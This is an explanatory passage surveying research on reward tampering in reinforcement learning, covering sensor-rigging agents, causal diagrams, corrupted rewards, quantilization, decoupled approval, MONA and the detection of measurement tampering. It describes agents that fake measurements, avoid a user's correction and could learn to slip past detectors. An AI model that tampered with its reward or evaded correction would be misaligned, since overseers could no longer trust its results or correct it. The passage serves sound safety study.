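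No real machine could consider every possible history, and approximations reintroduce some of the problems. Suppose a value learner looks only 10 steps ahead. One step later, it will take step 11 into account, which it now ignores. It therefore has a reason to modify itself so that it looks only nine steps ahead at that point, then eight, and so on. This is self-sabotage rather than lotus-eating, but it means a guarantee for the ideal value learner may not apply to one that somebody could build.

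### Using reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter tried to keep the convenience of a reward signal. In their design, an evaluator assigns a true reward to the state of the world. A self-delusion function, like the program in Ring and Orseau's delusion box, then turns the true reward into the reward the agent receives. The agent learns the evaluator's utility function from the reward it receives, and tries to maximize that function instead of the reward.

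Everitt and Hutter use a chess example to show that this change is not enough by itself. The agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that its evaluator wants it to win and a one-third chance that the evaluator wants it to lose. It could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only an evaluator who wanted it to lose would give 1 for a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing was the goal and count the loss as a success. Everitt and Hutter show that this agent rates every plan exactly as a reward maximizer would.

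The trouble is that the agent uses two sets of beliefs that don't match. When it predicts what reward it will receive, it takes the rigged sensor into account. When it interprets that reward, it treats the sensor as honest. Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree. In every state that might follow the action, and for every possible reward r, the agent must find that

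probability of receiving r = probability that r is the true reward

| Plan | Chance of receiving 1 | Chance that 1 is the true reward | Allowed? | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose with a rigged sensor | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |
| Lose with a working sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Keep the game level with a working sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The constraint rules out the plan to rig the sensor. Losing without rigging the sensor is then worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the agent does better by not losing. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under the constraint, the value of an action depends only on the states it may lead to and the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. Since the value doesn't depend on the received reward, the agent gains nothing by faking it.

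The constraint is based on a principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015): an agent shouldn't expect its own choice of action to shift its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction. It can still learn from what it observes after acting. For example, you learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside, not by deciding to open the door. The paper also describes an agent that is indifferent to which values it learns.

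The main attraction of the design is that, unlike Anja's modified AIXI, it doesn't require anyone to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter also tested it in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, and there were 10 possible utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state in which a rigged sensor reported 3. Under most settings, the constraint let the other agent choose only states with a working sensor.

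The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. The agent's two sets of beliefs also have to agree wherever the sensor works. To arrange this, designers may need some states in which they are sure the agent isn't deluding itself. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model, which had 10 utility functions, but a real machine would have to consider far more. A broken sensor can also satisfy the constraint. If the chess game is level, a sensor stuck at 0 reports what the agent expects. The agent has no motive to break the sensor, but the constraint wouldn't prevent an accident.

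### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for reasons to tamper by drawing causal influence diagrams. These have arrows from the agent's actions, through the world and the reward process, to the rewards it optimizes. The painting robot's diagram would include these two paths:

action → panels → image → reward

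action → counting program → reward

The owner wants the robot to earn its reward through the panels, but a reward maximizer will use whichever path yields the most reward. An agent has a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing is on a path from its actions to the reward. If a designer removes the path through the counting program, the robot no longer has a reason to edit the program. A diagram of these paths can rule out a reason to tamper but can't show that there is one, because an arrow means only that one thing might affect another.

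Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward is

D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so D should be 1 and R should be −1, but the program starts with these values reversed. The user stands nearby and corrects the values if the agent passes. The agent can also walk onto two tiles that switch D and R between −1 and 1.

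Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and only the final arrangement counts. The agent begins with D = −1 and R = 1.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score by the reward function it has now |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Switch D to 1 and gather everything | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Pass the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary reward maximizer chooses the plan that brings it a reward of 3. That plan is reward tampering because it changes how the program scores diamonds. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function scores the same plan at only 1, so it leaves the tiles alone. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

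However, this agent also walks around the user, because it predicts that being corrected would make it stop gathering rocks, which would be a loss by its present reward function. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals in this way, though the goal this agent protects is the result of a programming mistake.

Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't resist correction. It plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, whatever happens to D and R. It therefore predicts the same future whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. It sets off to gather rocks, passes the user on the way, receives the corrected values and gathers the diamond.

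This agent plans using a false assumption about its own future. It is also indifferent to correction, so if the user were standing in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there to be corrected. Nor does it have any reason to protect its reward function from an accident or a vandal. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

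In a third design, the agent treats the user's correction as evidence about the right reward function, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might interrogate people forcefully to get this evidence. The designers also have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, including when the agent has interfered. Another version avoids this by using the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the real user, but it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

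### Pictures of diamonds

None of these designs is enough to stop the agent from tampering with its camera. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its view. If the reward function counts the diamonds in view, it also counts the fake ones, so adding them scores well even under the agent's present reward function.

Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of basing reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its latest observation. An agent seeking diamonds then gains nothing by taping a picture of one to its lens, because it knows that it hasn't found a diamond. But the reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores its belief about an object as the pair (0.9, 0.1), meaning 90 percent confidence that it is a diamond and 10 percent that it is a rock. If later training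 reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a program that still reads the first number as "diamond" will reward the agent for finding rocks. The agent's observations also have to reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, a combination of these designs can remove the agent's reason for both kinds of tampering. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is false if others can read the reward function. For example, the agent might rewrite its reward function to convince somebody that it will cooperate, much as Omohundro's agent might adopt a desire for revenge.

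Turner's argument raises a more serious difficulty for trained systems. The diagrams show what an agent would do if it optimized the objective its designers chose. Training might instead produce a system with some other goal, a possibility Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A robot could therefore train on a well-designed objective and still come to care about camera images. Everitt and colleagues call for practical algorithms and for experiments in settings where tampering is possible. *REALab* (2020) is a framework built for such experiments.

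### When some rewards are false

An agent that uses reward as evidence still has a problem if some of the evidence is false. Everitt and Hutter assumed that sensors work unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

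In this model, each state has a true reward and a received reward, which may differ. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start. If any combination of true and false rewards is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible. The robot can suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes may be the false one, and the robot can't work out which from anything it receives.

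They then made the problem easier by limiting the number of states with false rewards, letting the agent stay in any state, and making high rewards common. In the worst case, an agent that used reward as evidence still did as badly as one that maximized it, and both lost nearly all the reward they could have had. With 100 states where the reward might be false, the average loss could reach 0.99 out of 1.

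To see why, suppose two worlds give a robot exactly the same rewards. In one, the state that looks best is best. In the other, that state's reward is false, and the best state looks poor. The robot must act the same way in both worlds, so it fails in at least one. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how often the robot would fail. But it shows that an agent can try to learn its owner's goal and still stay in the shower.

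Richer data can help an agent detect false rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so it never receives evidence against the false reading. If it can ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is good, it gets an answer in a place where its sensor works. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state from a place known to be safe, or from enough different places. If at most q places give false readings, it needs to check from more than 2q places. If two places are bad, five are enough, because the three correct readings outnumber the two false ones.

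They expect careful human evaluations and stories about what people value to meet this condition more easily than ordinary rewards do. An agent that learns by watching people is a borderline case. It sees what a person does only when they are in the same place, so if it consistently misreads people in one place, it may have no other evidence about that place to correct the mistake.

The majority vote works if the errors come from where the agent is standing, but not if they come from the person answering. Someone who wrongly believes the panels are blue will give the same answer in all five rooms. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken or irrational people probably require different assumptions.

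### Choosing at random among good options

Where an agent can't check its rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest making it optimize less hard through quantilization, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose received reward is above some threshold. A robot that had found 20 rewarding places in the house, including the shower, would have a 1 in 20 chance of settling in the shower.

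If at most q of n states have false rewards, and high rewards are common enough, a suitable threshold limits the average loss to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

This is about 0.06 with one false state in 1,000 and 0.36 with one in 25. With one in four, it is 0.75, which is a very weak guarantee.

The idea was tested on a grid where some tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, one tile appeared to give 1 but was worth nothing, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Each type of agent completed 100 runs of a million steps. The two ordinary agents were Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and a version called softmax that chooses better-looking actions more often but not always.

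| Agent | Average received reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.0092 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the worthless tile, and the quantilizing agents earned roughly 70 to 80 times as much true reward. Judged by received reward alone, Q-learning would look as good as the quantilizing agents.

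The quantilizing agents were much riskier than their averages suggest. Their true rewards had standard deviations between 0.32 and 0.39, because each agent picked a tile and then stayed there. Suppose the list contained four good tiles and the worthless one. The agent would earn 0.9 in four runs out of five and nothing in the other, for an average of 0.72. A 20 percent chance of failure may be tolerable for a robot on a grid, but not for a machine that could do lasting harm by tampering.

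Softmax also chooses partly at random, but it chooses between actions. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the worthless one, a random choice will usually end in the worthless one. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states, so it has a 50 percent chance of avoiding the worthless one.

This protection depends on good options outnumbering false ones. The robot in the earlier examples could fake blue panels with a screen, a floodlight or coloured water. If a more capable robot found 12 ways to fake the job and four ways to do it, and all of them scored above the threshold, it would fake the job 75 percent of the time.

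Most real tasks also don't let an agent earn reward by staying in one place. In the longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues point out that many plans may get their reward from the same false state, so picking among plans at random wouldn't help. They define a more general agent that compares where each plan's reward comes from, but say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

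### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Other designs change how training uses feedback. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind proposed decoupled approval, which takes the idea of checking a state from somewhere else and applies it to single actions. The agent chooses one action to carry out and separately chooses another to ask its supervisor about. Training then makes the action the agent asked about more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's answer.

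Suppose the supervisor would give 1 point for painting and 0 for holding up the blue screen, but holding up the screen corrupts the feedback channel and adds 5 to whatever score the supervisor gives.

| What the robot actually does | Recorded approval for painting | Recorded approval for the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Paints | 1 | 0 |
| Holds up the screen | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the robot gets feedback only on what it has done. Painting gets an approval of 1 and holding up the screen gets 5, so training reinforces holding up the screen. With decoupled approval, the robot sometimes requests feedback on painting while holding up the screen. If it does each action half the time, the average recorded approval is 3.5 for painting and 2.5 for the screen. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so painting still has the higher average.

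The method fails if tampering changes the answers unequally. Suppose holding up the screen made the channel record 5 for the screen and 0 for painting. The averages would then be 2.5 for the screen and 0.5 for painting, and training would favour the screen. Most accidental faults probably change all the answers equally, but an agent that understood the method could try to cause one that didn't. The supervisor also has to judge an action before seeing its results, which is hard if the action is one step in a long plan.

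### Keeping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps

Some tampering takes several steps. Suppose the robot first attaches a screen over the lens and then presses a button marked "done", which starts the count and brings a reward of 100. Attaching the screen earns nothing immediately, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the earlier steps that led to a reward, so the robot learns to attach the screen.

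Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a 2025 method from Google DeepMind, cuts this connection. It rewards each step based on the immediate reward and a supervisor's opinion of how useful the step is likely to be, without passing credit back from later rewards. The supervisor might give 10 points for picking up a brush, because painting is a sensible way to get blue panels, and nothing for covering the lens. The robot then learns to pick up the brush, even though covering the lens would have led to a reward of 100. The supervisor only has to see no good reason for covering the lens, and doesn't have to recognize it as cheating.

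The DeepMind researchers tested MONA in a simulated grid where an agent earned reward for each box it pushed into a hole, though they wanted it to push in only one. A camera pointed at the hole ended the run when it detected a box there. The agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more when it had ordinary training, but with MONA it learned to push in one box without blocking the camera.

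The experiment is closer to the original worry than the tomato garden was, because blocking the camera was rewarded only later. But MONA doesn't prevent tampering that is rewarded in the same step. A model that writes an answer and its own grade together, like the ones Africa and Ting trained, could still learn to write "1". The method also gives up some useful ability, because it won't reinforce a clever sequence of steps that the robot discovers but the supervisor doesn't understand, even if the result would have been excellent. If supervisors start approving of steps because they have seen high scores follow them, later rewards influence training again through the supervisors' approval.

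In MONA, the supervisor's approval can reflect consequences far in the future, unlike in a machine that is simply built to plan a short way ahead. The robot can work on a long project without having learned from the project's final score how to fake that score.

### Detecting a false measurement

Owners can also accept that a machine may tamper with its inputs and try to detect the tampering. Suppose they check the painting robot with a camera, a scale that registers the weight of the paint, and a sensor that detects paint fumes. If the three disagree, something is wrong. If all three indicate that the panels are painted, the robot has either painted them or faked all three readings.

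Researchers who study how to detect measurement tampering try to tell these two cases apart. One approach is to collect examples in which people are sure that the measurements haven't been tampered with, and study what happens inside the machine's model when it predicts good readings. On an ordinary job, the model predicts a blue image because it predicts blue panels. If it predicts the same image because it predicts a screen, its internal calculation may be different, and a detector could flag the difference.

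The detector has to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty, because a robot that used a spray gun for the first time would also produce good readings for an unusual reason. False alarms are also a practical problem. Suppose the robot fakes 100 jobs out of 100,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest jobs. It would flag 95 fakes and 999 honest jobs, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

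The detector stays useful if owners respond to an alarm by stopping the robot and investigating. If they instead use alarms as a penalty in training, they reward whatever avoids an alarm. The robot may then stop faking, or it may learn to fake in a way that the detector misses. METR had a similar worry about later models that might appear better behaved than Sol.

### Securing the sensor

A simpler approach is to leave the agent unchanged and protect the process that scores it. The owner could seal the camera, encrypt its signal, or run the counting program on a computer the robot can't reach, as Lenat did when he moved the code that judged Eurisko. In their work on causal diagrams, Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

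A lock makes a path in a causal diagram harder for the robot to use but doesn't remove the path. The robot that is scored on its camera image, for example, nets 40 points from painting. Suppose that trying to fake the image loses the robot 1 point and, if it works, gains it 100. Behind a strong lock, an attempt has a 1 percent chance of working and is worth 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 0 points on average, so the robot paints. If the robot gets good enough at defeating locks that its chance of success rises above 41 percent, an attempt is worth more than 40 points, and the robot will try to fake the image.

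A lock makes tampering harder, like the extra effort for the screen in the earlier example, but leaves the robot's goal unchanged. The owner therefore has to keep improving the lock as the robot becomes more capable and protect every route to the score, including the people who maintain it.

Security may achieve more during training. If Turner is right that a system comes to want things that accompanied its rewards, a lock that holds throughout training could influence what the system ends up wanting, because tampering would never earn a reward and training could not make it a habit. Even with the lock, the robot could still learn to want blue images.

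### How the designers know

The designers of all these systems have much the same problem as the agent. They have to look, measure and ask to find out whether the panels are blue, whether a sensor is accurate and whether a supervisor has judged well, and someone or something may have interfered with what they find.

The difficulty is greatest when people use a powerful predictive model to choose plans. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, warns that people may choose actions whose predicted results look good without knowing whether the results would actually be good or the measurements would be corrupted. If tampering is easier than achieving the goal, they may accidentally build very powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt the measurements.

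The same thing can happen when people choose between designs. Suppose a company tests 10 painting robots, each with a different safeguard, and keeps the one with the highest score. If nine robots paint 95 panels each and the tenth fakes a perfect 100, the company will keep the tenth, and its engineers may report that this safeguard works best. In a grid experiment by Everitt and colleagues, a quantilizing agent and Q-learning looked equally good by received reward. The researchers could tell them apart only because they had built the grid and knew what each tile was worth.

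With real panels, the owner can walk over and touch one. This is a good check because it takes very little effort and the robot doesn't control the owner's finger. Many jobs people would like to give to advanced AI have no such check. If a machine designs a drug to prevent a disease for 20 years, nobody can observe the result until 20 years have passed. Until then, the owner has trial data, the machine's explanation and the opinions of other experts, and would need some reason to think the machine had not influenced them.
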